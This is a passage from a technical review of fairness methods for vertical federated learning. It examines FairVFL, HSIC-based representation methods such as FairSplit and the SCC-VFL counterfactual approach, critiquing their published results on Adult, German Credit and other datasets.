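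6. The server recalculates a and sends it again. The phone company returns a new gradient, which the server carries back through the mapper: ∂L_adv/∂H = (∂L_adv/∂a)(∂a/∂H). Here L_adv is the discriminator's average error.
7. The server reverses the sign of this gradient, multiplies it by a weight λ and adds it to the bank's gradient. It updates its attention layers with the result, ∂L_task/∂H − λ ∂L_adv/∂H, and sends each company the part that concerns its local representation.

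The mapper and the discriminator together do the job of the adversary in ordinary adversarial debiasing. One runs on the server and the other at the phone company, so neither the sex column nor the full unified representation has to move between them.

Companies can jointly remove a proxy that none of them could remove alone. In a simplified example, let s be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The shop's feature is s + e₁ and the phone company's is s + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are jointly independent of s. Each feature is a proxy for sex, but subtracting one from the other leaves e₁ − e₂, which contains no information about sex. The reversed gradients push the joint model towards combinations of this kind.

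The model needs the sex column only during training, so the bank can score a new applicant without anyone looking up the applicant's sex. Group-specific thresholds require that lookup for each applicant.

### Stripping other private information from what the server sends

The phone company could learn something about a customer's debts or purchases even from a vector of 32 numbers. Qi and colleagues therefore add contrastive adversarial learning, which trains the mapper to remove everything except the sensitive attribute.

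The server takes a customer's protected representation a and two unified representations. One is H, from which it calculated a, and the other, H⁻, belongs to a different customer. A second discriminator, C, learns to pick the right one. Its loss is

L_con = −ln [e^C(a,H) / (e^C(a,H) + e^C(a,H⁻))].

If C scores the right representation 2 and the wrong one 0, it assigns a probability of 0.88 to the right answer, and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The server then adjusts the mapper to increase this loss. The server does all of this before it sends a to the phone company.

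The second customer should be the same sex as the first. If *a* contains only the information "woman", C cannot tell which of two women it came from, so the mapper has nothing left to remove. If the second customer were a man, C could use sex to tell the two apart, and the mapper would learn to remove sex as well.

But the server has no record of anyone's sex, so it ranks the other customers in the batch by how similar their protected representations are to a. It then picks one at random from the top five, who probably share the first customer's sex.

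This workaround may have a weakness. If a contains both sex and education, the most similar customers will often share both. C then can't use education to tell them apart, so training does little to make the mapper remove education. The small batches of 32 customers reduce the problem, because the five nearest customers are unlikely to match in every respect.

In a test on Adult, five attackers tried to infer people's education and family relationship from the protected representations. These were very informative without contrastive adversarial learning, but when it was used the attackers did about as well as random guessing. The published results cover only those two features. They may also be too favourable if the attackers used the finished model, because by then H contains little information about sex, which leaves little for a to carry. The phone company receives protected representations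 from the first round onwards, and the early ones contain more information.

### Why stronger privacy weakens the fairness signal

For one sensitive attribute, Qi and colleagues write the overall loss as

L = L_task − λL_adv − γL_con.

The first term favours accurate predictions, λ sets how strongly training removes the sensitive attribute from H, and γ sets how strongly it removes other private information from a. If there are several sensitive attributes, each has its own λ and γ. The formula is a summary, because no single part of the system minimises all of it. The contrastive term changes only the mapper, while the term with λ changes H and the networks that produce it. The mapper also receives the gradient from step 5, which pushes it towards keeping information about sex.

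On Adult, λ was 100 for sex and 10 for age. Raising λ made each attribute harder to recover from H, until further increases made little difference.

A less obvious drawback of raising γ is that it can leave information about sex in H. The mapper cannot fully separate a customer's sex from the purchases that reveal it, so removing more information about purchases also removes some information about sex. By the chain rule in step 6, information that the mapper drops produces no fairness gradient. For example, if H consists of two numbers that both reveal sex and the mapper passes on only the first, training removes the information about sex from the first number and leaves the second unchanged.

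In the extreme case, the mapper gives every customer the same a. Then ∂a/∂H is zero, so H receives no correction, however much it reveals about the sensitive attribute. The phone company's discriminator would fail completely, which would wrongly suggest that H hides the attribute.

Qi and colleagues observed a milder version of this trade-off. As γ rose, attackers learned less about education and family relationship from a, but more about sex and age from H. They chose γ = 0.25, where attacks on both kinds of information were about as accurate as random guessing.

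### Results on Adult, news and CelebA

Qi and colleagues compared FairVFL with three methods that train on pooled data: FairGo, FairSM and FairRec. FairSM, from *Personalized Counterfactual Fairness in Recommendation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021), trains filters that remove chosen attributes from a user's representation. FairGo also filters representations adversarially, and FairRec separates the part of a representation that carries the bias from the rest.

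The table gives averages over five runs. The sex and age columns show the attackers' F1 scores, so lower is better. The Adult results are for an ordinary neural network (MLP), and the news results are for a recommendation model called NAML. AUC is the percentage chance that the model ranks an article the reader clicked above one they did not, so 50 is equivalent to random ranking.

| Method | Adult: accuracy | Sex | Age | News: AUC | Sex | Age | CelebA: accuracy | Sex |
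|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VFL without correction | 81.47 | 79.05 | 47.48 | 63.93 | 69.72 | 20.09 | 91.92 | 87.27 |
| FairVFL | 76.74 | 50.31 | 15.50 | 60.41 | 53.38 | 15.55 | 90.45 | 51.43 |
| FairGo (pooled) | 77.97 | 50.92 | 15.92 | 60.73 | 54.08 | 15.93 | 90.96 | 51.59 |
| FairSM (pooled) | 77.57 | 50.66 | 15.55 | 60.59 | 54.13 | 15.74 | 90.32 | 52.59 |
| FairRec (pooled) | 77.59 | 50.94 | 15.75 | 60.69 | 54.47 | 15.67 | 90.70 | 52.41 |

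FairVFL did about as well as the pooled methods, so most of the lost accuracy comes from hiding sex and age, and little from splitting the columns. Two other models on Adult and two on the news data gave similar results. When Qi and colleagues switched off the adversarial training for sex or age, that attribute became easy to recover again.

The comparison is narrow, because all three pooled methods use adversarial learning and the fairness columns measure exactly what such methods train for. It excludes the constrained method and any other approach that targets the decisions directly.

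FairVFL's loss of accuracy on Adult is larger than it looks, because always predicting the lower income would already be right for 75.2% of people (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026, *FAIRSPLIT*). The uncorrected model beats that constant prediction by 6.3 percentage points, while FairVFL beats it by only 1.5.

FairVFL does not predict the lower income for everyone. That would give an F1 score of about 43 or 65, depending on how one averages the two income classes, whereas FairVFL scored 77.87, almost the same as the uncorrected model's 77.82. FairVFL probably predicts high incomes more often than the uncorrected model, which would mean more false positives and fewer false negatives. Qi and colleagues don't report which people received these predictions.

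Accuracy on CelebA fell by only 1.5 points, perhaps because the task was to recognise a smile, and smiling is less related to a person's sex than income is.

The attack score for sex also varied across the five runs, with a standard deviation of 5.0 points on Adult and 7.8 on CelebA, so a CelebA run one standard deviation above the average would score 59. A bank would use only one trained model and would have to arrange a separate attack on that model.

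The extra communication is modest. Each sensitive attribute requires four transfers per round, two sending *a* to the phone company and two returning a gradient. With 32 customers per batch, sex and age together add 4 × 32 × (32 + 64) = 12,288 numbers. This is an increase of about 12% over ordinary training with three platforms, which exchanges about 102,400 numbers, counting the traffic between the server and the bank. Delay is the bigger problem, because each attribute adds two round trips to every training round. Qi and colleagues name it as FairVFL's main limitation.

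### Equal approval rates follow, but counterfactual fairness may not

If H is statistically independent of sex, so is everything the bank calculates from H alone, and the model satisfies demographic parity.

If the groups repay at different rates, a bank that approves them at equal rates must make some errors. In the earlier example, 60% of women and 80% of men repay. If the bank approves a share q of each group, it misjudges at least |q − 0.6| of the women and |q − 0.8| of the men. These two error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points, whatever q is. Shkabrii and colleagues cite a general version of this result by Zhao and Gordon. On Adult, the corresponding figure is 19.8 points. As the first section showed, a useful model with equal approval rates also can't satisfy equalized odds when repayment rates differ.

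Qi and colleagues, however, aim for counterfactual fairness. They rely on Li and colleagues' argument that sex affects a recommendation only through the user's representation, so making the representation independent of sex is enough. But independence only means that representations have the same distribution for women and men, which doesn't guarantee that a particular woman would get the same recommendations had she been a man, as counterfactual fairness requires.

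Suppose H is 0 for half of the customers of each sex and 1 for the other half, so it is independent of sex, and the bank approves everyone with a 1. Changing customers' sex might leave every customer's H the same, or it might switch every customer's H between 0 and 1. Both cases produce the same data and approval rates. The model is counterfactually fair in the first case, but in the second, every customer would have received the opposite decision had their sex been different.

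*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) gives a version with continuous measurements. A predictor scores people by how far they are above or below their group's average. The scores have the same distribution in both groups, so the predictor satisfies demographic parity. But whether a woman who ranks high among women would also have ranked high among men depends on how closely her actual measurements are related to the ones she would have had as a man, and no dataset contains both.

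Silva was responding to *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022), which argues that any predictor with demographic parity becomes counterfactually fair after a trivial modification. The modification calculates a quantity and treats it as a background factor that sex does not influence. Silva replies convincingly that calling a calculated quantity a background factor does not make it a real cause of anything. The equivalence holds only under strong causal assumptions. Counterfactual fairness also implies demographic parity only under certain conditions, which Kusner and colleagues set out in an appendix.

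A bank could still defend FairVFL as counterfactually fair if it could justify such assumptions. In the example with e₁ − e₂, the result is counterfactually fair if e₁ and e₂ describe traits that would have been the same had the customer been the other sex, but the bank cannot confirm this from the training data.

Hiding sex completely may also remove more information than a lender has to. Wasif and colleagues criticise this family of methods for often failing to separate proxies from features that policy permits. If salaries differ between women and men, FairVFL tends to remove the part of salary related to sex, even where the law lets the bank consider it.

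### What the attackers can miss

Li and colleagues prove that adversarial learning makes a representation independent of the sensitive attribute if the networks are flexible enough, the discriminator becomes as good as possible during training, and the representation keeps improving against it. Qi and colleagues update their discriminator only once before each correction, compared with ten times for Li and colleagues, and they give it *a* instead of *H*. The proof therefore does not cover FairVFL as they trained it, so the evidence that it hides the sensitive attribute has to come from the attacks.

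There is good evidence that information about a sensitive attribute can survive adversarial training. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained classifiers on tweets while an adversary tried to predict the author's race, gender or age. By the end, the adversary was right only about 50% of the time, which is what guessing would give. They then trained a new attacker with the same design on the finished representations. The table shows how often this attacker was right.

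| Main task | Attribute | No adversary in training | Adversary in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a tweet | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Whether a tweet mentions another user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Whether a tweet mentions another user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Whether a tweet mentions another user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversarial training removed very little information about gender and age. The attack on race in the sentiment task did even better, at 59.7%, on tweets that neither model had seen. Larger adversaries, a heavier weight on the adversary and several adversaries at once all helped, but none removed the information completely, probably because the representation only has to defeat the adversary in its current state, and a new attacker can find patterns that this adversary missed.

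Later studies found the same problem. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that adversarial training made attributes harder to recover but did not eliminate them. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports that part of the protected information could still be recovered after earlier adversarial and non-adversarial removal methods had been applied. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes removing information so that attackers that can find complex patterns cannot recover it as "largely an open problem".

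Qi and colleagues took the main precaution of testing the finished representation with five attackers separate from the discriminator used in training. But their F1 score can fail to detect weak information when one group is larger than the other. In Adult, 32.5% of the people are women. Suppose H sorts people into two equal halves, with 20% women in the first and 45% in the second. Men are the majority in both halves, so an attacker's best guess is "man" for everyone. Averaged over the two sexes, its F1 score is about 40, lower than random guessing would give. Yet a model that predicted a high income only for the first half would select 31% of the women and 59% of the men, a gap of 28 percentage points.

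Li and colleagues measured their own attacks by AUC, which would be about 0.64 in this example and would reveal the problem. In their tests on film recommendations, filtering reduced the AUC for gender from 0.70–0.79 to 0.50–0.61, so some of the filtered representations still leaked information about gender.

The simplest check would be to compare decisions across groups, but Qi and colleagues report no approval rates or error rates by group. Shkabrii and colleagues tested the adversarial method of Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, which acts on the prediction instead of the representation, on the Adult dataset. It reduced the demographic parity gap from 19.4 to 6.1 percentage points, but the gap in true positive rates grew from 9.3 to 21.8. FairVFL could have a similar side effect that its published results would not show.

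### Gradients that depend on sex

The phone company never sends a customer's sex, but the gradients it returns can reveal that attribute, as in ordinary adversarial debiasing. The server receives two gradients for each customer in every round.

Qi and colleagues assume the server is trustworthy, and their privacy condition concerns leaks between platforms. In the original example, the bank is also the server, so it could learn what the phone company was meant to keep from it. Qi and colleagues suggest adding noise to the gradients for differential privacy, but their experiments don't show how much this would weaken the correction.

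### Newer methods with guarantees

*Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) attributes the search for alternatives to two problems with adversarial training, its instability and its lack of formal guarantees. Several recent methods replace the adversary with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which measures dependence directly. For a batch of n customers, one builds a table K of how similar each pair's representations are, and a table L with 1 for pairs of the same sex and 0 for mixed pairs. After centring both tables so that their rows and columns average zero,

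HSIC = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (n − 1)².

HSIC is large if people of the same sex tend to have similar representations. With a suitable measure of similarity, HSIC's true value is zero only if the representation and sex are independent. An estimate from a limited sample can miss some dependence.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, 2026) combine HSIC with a decoder trained to rebuild the original representation from the cleaned one and the sensitive attribute. They prove that if the decoder succeeds perfectly and the cleaned representation is independent of the attribute, the cleaned representation keeps all the other information. The proof assumes that this other information is unrelated to the attribute, which is doubtful if, for example, the attribute is sex and the other information includes salary. In a simulation, small departures from this assumption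 did little harm. The guarantee requires perfect reconstruction and full independence, which training may not achieve.

FairSplit (Shkabrii et al., October 2026) divides the numbers in a representation between a Fair Space, the only part the classifier uses, and a Sensitive Space, which collects information about the sensitive attribute. A number goes into the Fair Space if it varies less among people with the same label than among people who share a sensitive attribute such as sex. Training reduces the Fair Space's statistical dependence on the sensitive attribute, as measured by the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), and increases the Sensitive Space's.

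For a classifier that takes weighted sums of the Fair Space, they prove that

gap ≤ c · B · √(K_y · d) · √HSIC.

The gap is the largest difference between two groups' average scores. K_y is the number of scores the classifier produces, d the size of the Fair Space, B the largest weight, and c a constant that depends on the sizes of the groups. This bound uses a simpler, linear form of HSIC that depends only on differences between the groups' average representations.

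Suppose half the customers are women, and the Fair Space is a single number that also serves as the score. It averages 0.6 for women and 0.4 for men. Then c is 2.83 and HSIC is 0.005, so the bound is 2.83 × √0.005 = 0.2, exactly the true gap. In the experiments, the bound was 2.0 times the true gap on Adult and 14.3 times on Compas, where the smallest group made up 5% of the people. The bound limits the gap in average scores, so approval rates can still differ.

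FairSplit reduced the demographic parity gap on the Adult dataset from 19.4 to 1.0 percentage points. Average precision, which measures how well the model ranks people by income, fell from 76.7 to 72.9. A neural network could still recover sex from the Fair Space representation with a balanced accuracy of 78.5%, compared with 79.1% without correction. A representation can therefore reveal sex even when the parity gap in decisions is small, so the accuracy of such an attack is a poor substitute for measuring the gap.

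FairSplit trains on centralised data. In a vertical system, these are the facts each part would have to join for the same customer:

| Quantity in FairSplit | Representation | Label | Sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | Yes | Yes | No |
| Variation among people with the same label | Yes | Yes | No |
| Variation among people in the same group | Yes | No | Yes |
| Choice of Fair Space, which compares the two variations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
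| HSIC of the Fair Space and of the Sensitive Space | Yes | No | Yes |
| Group sizes in the bound | No | No | Yes |
| Classifier weights and size of the Fair Space in the bound | No | No | No |

Checking the bound after training would be fairly easy, because it needs only the average representation and size of each group, which secure computation could supply. Training is harder, because the correction for each customer depends on that customer's sex. If the server sent the phone company the similarity table K instead of the representations, the gradient returned for Kᵢⱼ would be Lᵢⱼ/(n − 1)², which is positive for pairs of the same sex and negative for mixed pairs. A single reply would let the server divide the whole batch into two groups. Simai and colleagues' method would have the same difficulty, and its decoder also needs the sensitive attribute as an input.

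The phone company could instead send a noisy copy of the sex column, flipping each entry with a probability of 30%. This gives differential privacy for each entry with ε = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. On CelebA, however, flipping 30% of the entries removed FairSplit's entire fairness gain. Missing entries did less damage. With 30% of them absent, the demographic parity gap was 28.0 percentage points, compared with 18.3 with complete data and 52.8 without correction. Relying on volunteers, as suggested earlier for adversarial debiasing, might therefore work better than using noisy data about everyone, if the volunteers are typical customers.

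## Can each person's prediction be made stable against a change in their sensitive attribute?

SCC-VFL (Selective Counterfactual Consistency for Vertical Federated Learning) targets fairness for individuals instead of groups. Wasif and colleagues presented it in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing. It builds on counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's prediction would be the same if their sensitive attribute were different. In the published tests, very few predictions changed when the researchers edited features linked to the sensitive attribute. However, the researchers may have used milder edits to test SCC-VFL than to test the methods they compared it with, and the method as described never edits the features that a lender is not supposed to rely on.

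### Three roles for features

In Wasif and colleagues' credit example, the sensitive attribute is age and the applicant is 25. Several institutions hold the applicant's features, and each feature has one of three roles.

| Role | Meaning | Examples | In the "older" version of the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-descendant | Age does not affect it | Loan amount, loan duration | Stays the same |
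| Permitted mediator | Age affects it, and the lender may rely on it | Employment tenure, credit history | Changes to a value plausible for an older person |
| Impermissible proxy | Age affects it, and the lender must not rely on it | Housing status, number of dependents | Stays the same, while an adversary is used to hide age |

Statistics can help identify the features that age affects, but people have to decide, in a declared policy, which of those features a lender may use.

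*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar division, and people must choose what belongs in each of its two categories. Its example is the University of California, Berkeley, which once admitted a smaller share of women than of men. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjustment for this their admission rate was slightly higher than men's. Someone who accepts choice of department as a legitimate reason for the gap sees no discrimination in these figures, but someone who thinks schools had steered women away from certain subjects may disagree. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) concludes that the term has no single clear definition, since some existing definitions depend on statistical links, others on causal effects and others on intentions.

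Wasif and colleagues propose that a named group assign the roles. The group would include domain experts and at least one representative of the people affected. It would record its reasons, hear appeals and review the policy regularly.

Instead of following this procedure in their experiments, the researchers ranked features by how strongly they depended on the sensitive attribute, selected the top 60%, and labelled the top half of those as proxies. With 20 features, this always gives six proxies, six permitted mediators and eight non-descendants, whether age affects all of the features or none. Employment is a permitted mediator in the credit example but a proxy in the results for German Credit, one of the test datasets.

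A real policy group would also need accurate descriptions of the features. The top-ranked proxy in German Credit is a field that combines marital status and sex. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that users cannot read a person's sex from this field, although an error in the official documentation leads them to believe they can. The heart disease data that Wasif and colleagues use have a similar problem. Pattabhi's *Typical Angina, Reversed* (2026) found that the chest-pain codes run in the opposite order to their documentation, so the label "asymptomatic" marks patients with typical angina. This hardly affects the accuracy of ordinary models, but a doctor who used the labels to assign roles would be judging the wrong symptom.

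### How the method works

The bank is the server and has the labels, while a trusted party holds everyone's age. The method has four main steps:

1. The trusted party counts how often each age group occurs with each value of a feature. It adds noise to the table for differential privacy and releases the result as a summary of age.
2. Each party tests which of its features respond to age. An employer, for example, predicts employment tenure from its other features, once with the age summary and once without. It checks how much the summary improves the prediction and whether the remaining errors still depend on age. The policy group uses these results to assign the roles.
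3. Each party trains a generator, a small neural network that learns which mediator values are plausible for a given age group. The generator edits the mediators and copies everything else. An adversary tries to recover age from the proxies and non-descendants, and the party trains its model to make the adversary fail.
4. Each party sends the server two representations of every customer, one from the real features and one from the edited features. The server makes a prediction from each and penalises the difference.

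The training objective is

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(Hᵢ), yᵢ) + λ(1/n) Σᵢ |f(Hᵢ) − f(H′ᵢ)| + V.

Hᵢ is the unified representation of customer i's real features, H′ᵢ is that of the edited features, and f is the model's score before it is converted to a probability. The first term is the ordinary prediction loss, and λ weights the stability penalty. V stands for terms that keep the edits plausible and limit what the proxies reveal about age.

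Suppose the 25-year-old has worked for two years, and the generator estimates that a comparable older applicant would have worked for six. The model adds 0.1 to the score for each year of work, the rest of the application contributes −0.4, and the bank approves scores above zero. The real applicant scores −0.2, a repayment probability of 45%. The older version scores 0.2, a probability of 55%. The bank would refuse the first and approve the second, which counts as a flip. The flip rate is the share of people whose predicted outcome changes in this way.

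The applicant contributes λ × 0.4/n to the penalty. Training can reduce this by giving employment tenure less weight. With a weight of 0.05 per year, the two scores are −0.3 and −0.1, so the difference falls to 0.2. The prediction is now stable, but only because the model rejects both versions of the applicant.

### The edits change the permitted features

In this example, the penalty weakens the model's use of employment tenure, which the policy allows. A model that decided only by housing status, which the policy forbids, would incur no penalty, because the edits leave housing unchanged. Both predictions would be identical and the flip rate would be zero. The adversary offers some protection, but it acts on how much the proxies reveal about age and does not measure their influence on the decision.

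Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, define a standard that fits the three roles better. A decision is fair to a person if it would be the same had their sensitive attribute been different along the unfair pathways only. Testing the loan decision this way means changing housing status and number of dependents to what they would be for an older applicant, and leaving tenure and credit history alone. If every pathway is unfair, the standard becomes ordinary counterfactual fairness, as *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) explains, and the test changes all four features. Neither standard calls for changing only the permitted features, as SCC-VFL does.

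Wasif and colleagues describe their penalty as targeting "impermissible sensitive influence". Elsewhere they claim only that predictions stay stable under modest changes to permitted features, which is a better description. This stability may help an applicant whose outcome would otherwise depend on a few months of employment, but it does not remove the influence of the proxies.

The experiments may have edited proxies after all. In one German Credit example, the generator changed employment and housing, which the same appendix lists as proxies. If the generator generally changed proxies, the results are more informative about them than the method's description suggests, but the method tested was not the one described.

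The edits are also hard to check, because nobody can observe the same applicant at a different age. The generator learns from other people what older applicants with similar records look like. In *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models*, Kher and colleagues (2025) argue that existing methods struggle to generate examples that respect the causal structure, and that their penalties only approximate the definition of counterfactual fairness. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) adds that researchers generally cannot validate the true causal model.

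### Results on credit, health, justice and census data

Wasif and colleagues divided the features of each dataset among three parties and averaged the results over 30 runs. They tested each dataset with a random split into training and test data, and again with a "non-IID" split, in which the training and test data have different mixes of groups.

They compared SCC-VFL with four simpler versions of their own system, modelled on earlier work, but not with the constrained method or FairVFL. These are the results for German Credit, where the task is to predict default and the sensitive attribute is whether a person is under 25.

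| Method | Accuracy, random split | Flip rate | Accuracy, non-IID split | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary on the unified representation, no edits in training | 71.8% | 0.97% | 72.0% | 8.22% |
| Edits to all features | 73.1% | 1.56% | 72.9% | 7.00% |
| Edits to mediators, no protection against proxies | 73.2% | 1.30% | 73.2% | 6.24% |
| Stability penalty without a generator | 73.5% | 0.68% | 73.0% | 6.90% |
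| SCC-VFL | 72.2% | 0.09% | 72.4% | 0.12% |

The reduction of "up to 98%" that Wasif and colleagues claim compares 0.12% with 6.24%. On a test set of about 300 people, that is a drop from about 19 flips per run to one every three runs. With the random split, the other methods flipped only two to five predictions per run, which left much less to improve.

A useless model can also have a low flip rate. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) gives the ratio of good to bad customers in German Credit as 2.33 to 1. A model that predicted "good" for everyone would therefore be right 70% of the time, and its predictions would never flip. SCC-VFL is only about two percentage points more accurate than that.

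On the other datasets, SCC-VFL again had the lowest flip rates:

| Dataset (people) | Sensitive attribute | Random split: SCC-VFL / others | Non-IID split: SCC-VFL / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart Disease (about 300) | Sex | 2.11% / 9.13–12.60% | 0.05% / 0.83–15.21% |
| COMPAS, violent reoffending (about 6,000) | Race | 0.02% / 0.55–0.66% | 0.02% / 0.34–0.57% |
| ACS, income (60,000) | Race | 0.20% / 0.32–0.79% | 0.37% / 0.47–1.20% |
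| ACS, mobility (60,000) | Race | 0.02% / 0.25–0.46% | 0.36% / 0.64–1.53% |

ACS, a set of California records from a US census survey, is by far the largest of the datasets. On its income task, the advantage over the best competing method was modest. The mobility results contain an error. Wasif and colleagues report a flip rate of 0.022% with a standard deviation of 0.875 over 30 runs. A flip rate cannot be negative, so with that average the standard deviation could not exceed about 0.12, even if all the flips occurred in one run. The mobility figure for the non-IID split is impossible for the same reason.

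The heart disease results also look too good. SCC-VFL reached 98.2% accuracy with the random split, and a model that accurate would have an AUC of at least 0.96. In Pattabhi's tests on 303 patients from the same collection, standard models reached only 0.90 to 0.91. The cause is unclear. Duplicate records could explain it, because they can put the same patient in both the training and the test data, and Pattabhi found that a popular copy of the dataset has 1,025 rows but only 302 different patients. But Wasif and colleagues list about 300 people, so they probably did not use that copy.

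### Did every method face the same edits?

A fair comparison would apply the same edits to every model, but Wasif and colleagues do not say they did this. They report that SCC-VFL used a trained generator that edited only mediators, with edits scaled to between 20% and 25%, while the other methods used simpler generators that edited either mediators or all features. In one case study, the method that edits all features moved the mediators by a total of 0.52, compared with 0.25 for SCC-VFL.

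Smaller edits cause fewer flips even if the model is no more stable. In the loan example with the original weight of 0.1 per year, a full edit raises employment tenure from two years to six and flips the decision. A 20% edit raises tenure only to 2.8 years and the score from −0.2 to −0.12, so the bank still refuses the loan.

The researchers' own tests on German Credit suggest that the flip rate depends heavily on the generator. Regularisation keeps the generator's edits plausible. The flip rate was 0.93% without it and zero with even a little of it, although the model's accuracy and prediction loss hardly changed.

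The evidence for the stability penalty is contradictory. The researchers removed one component of SCC-VFL at a time on the random split of German Credit:

| Version | Accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 71.9% | 0.11% |
| Without the division into feature roles | 72.2% | 0.36% |
| Without the generator | 70.9% | 0.94% |
| Without the stability penalty | 71.7% | 0.63% |

According to this table, removing the penalty multiplies the flip rate by almost six. In a separate test of different penalty weights, however, the flip rate was zero at every weight, including a weight of zero. Accuracy was 71.87% each time, and the average difference between the real and edited scores rose slightly as the penalty grew stronger.

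One explanation is that training often ended before the penalty could have any effect. On German Credit, the penalty is set to start only after 40 epochs (passes through the training data), and the runs that the researchers timed lasted 40 epochs on average. Training stops after 35 epochs without improvement, so a 40-epoch run reached its best model at about the fifth epoch. The timed runs used smaller batches than the main settings specify, so the main results may have come from longer runs.

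The most convincing evidence of greater stability comes from an attack that searches for small changes to mediators that would flip a prediction, with the same size limit for every method. At the highest limit, the attack flipped 9.3% of SCC-VFL's predictions and 15.0% to 21.7% of the other methods'. SCC-VFL therefore seems to produce a more stable model, but it had 38% fewer flips than the best alternative, far less than a 98% reduction. The attack also searches for the most damaging changes, which may differ from those that a change of age would cause.

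The flip rate does not record the direction of a change either. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes separate rates for negative predictions that become positive and positive ones that become negative. If 18 young applicants would have received loans had they been older, and nobody would have lost one, the bank is clearly disadvantaging the young. Nine changes in each direction would produce the same flip rate, but the problem would be different.

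Wasif and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could settle the main question by testing all five methods with edits from one independent generator.

### What the parties learn about age

The differential privacy guarantee covers only the summary of age, and producing that summary is also a problem. To count how often young people have short employment tenures, someone has to match the trusted party's ages with the employer's records. Secure computation could produce the counts, but Wasif and colleagues do not explain how.

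They also report no value of ε. With the earlier setting of σ = 5, each table has an ε of about 0.97, but the noise in every cell would have a standard deviation five times the maximum size of the entire scaled table, so the tests in step 2 would mostly be ranking features by noise. Reducing σ to 0.05 would make the table readable but raise ε to about 97, too high for meaningful protection. A simple correction is to use noise with a standard deviation of σ. This would give the same guarantee, because adding or removing one person changes one count by 1, and scaling the table down never increases that difference. Noise of 5 would barely distort counts in the hundreds. But each feature needs its own table, and for 20 features the values of ε add up to about 19 under the simplest accounting.

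The other steps need information about each person that a table of counts cannot supply. In step 2, the employer uses the age summary as an input to predict each customer's tenure, so the summary would need a separate value for each customer. The proof does not cover releasing such values. The generator also takes each person's sensitive attribute as an input during training. The employer also has to know which version of a customer to generate. If there are only two age groups, a request for an "older" version reveals that the customer is young. Generating both versions of everyone would prevent this leak but would require more computation and more messages. On their project page, Wasif and colleagues state that the sensitive attribute never leaves the trusted party, but the training procedure they describe does not guarantee this.

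They also tested how well an attacker could recover age from the finished representations for German Credit. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. After 80 epochs of training, the attacker was right 57.9% of the time against SCC-VFL and 62.0% to 62.5% against the other methods. This is a small improvement, given that results varied by four to six points between runs. After 10 epochs there was no clear difference. The test covers only the finished representations, so it would miss anything the employer learned from the requests during training.

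### Running costs

Training on German Credit took about one second on an ordinary processor, and the parties exchanged 125 to 147 megabytes of feature data in total. The total grows with the number of epochs because the parties send new representations in each one. Sending an edited version alongside each original roughly doubles the traffic. If traffic grew in proportion to the number of people, a million customers would require more than 200 gigabytes.

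The time is a poor guide to a real deployment because Wasif and colleagues simulated the parties with a single neural network that receives all their features joined together. The simulation has no communication delays, and the first layer of such a network can combine features from different parties, which separate companies could not do without sharing their features.

### Stable predictions and unequal groups

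Wasif and colleagues state that stability does not guarantee equal treatment of groups or justice. For example, if the policy permits a lender to use credit history, the model can still disadvantage young applicants because they have had less time to build one.

A bank that monitored only the flip rate would miss the large differences that can remain between groups, as the ACS income results show. With the random split, only 0.20% of SCC-VFL's predictions flipped. Yet the share of people predicted to have a high income differed by 57.7 percentage points between the racial groups with the highest and lowest shares, compared with 58.2 points for the baseline model. The largest difference in true or false positive rates was 57.5 points, down from 60.6. Some of the roughly nine groups are probably small, which can exaggerate the largest gap, but this affects both models.

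## What if the sensitive attribute must stay with an outsider or be seen by nobody?

The bank can train a fairer model, or measure how unfair its current one is, without being told anyone's sex. An outsider that holds this data can screen candidate models for the bank, but its answers gradually reveal the customers' sex. Secure computation reveals much less but is slow. Customers can also report their sex with deliberate random errors, which takes little computation but makes the gap between groups harder to measure. Most of this work assumes that one organisation holds every feature except the sensitive attribute, so the methods would need changes before the bank, the shop and the phone company could use them.

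### An outsider that filters random models

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *A Distributed Fair Machine Learning Framework with Private Demographic Data Protection*, divide the data between a data centre, which has the features and labels, and a third party, which has only the sensitive attribute. Suppose for now that the bank is the data centre and has every feature. The method has five steps:

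1. The bank generates m random models, h₁ to h_m, drawing every weight from a normal distribution with mean zero.
2. It applies each model to all the training customers.
3. It sends the m lists of predictions to the third party.
4. The third party calculates the covariance between each list and s, and tells the bank which models satisfy |cov(h(x), s)| ≤ ρ.
5. The bank combines the k models that passed into f = α₁h₁ + … + α_kh_k (renumbered from 1 to k), and uses its labels to find the best coefficients α.

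When s is 0 or 1, the covariance is the gap between the groups' average predictions, multiplied by the two groups' shares of the customers. If half the customers are women, and a model gives women an average of 0.42 and men 0.40, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.005. With ρ = 0.01, this model passes. A model that gave women an average of 0.50 and men 0.40 would have a covariance of 0.025 and fail.

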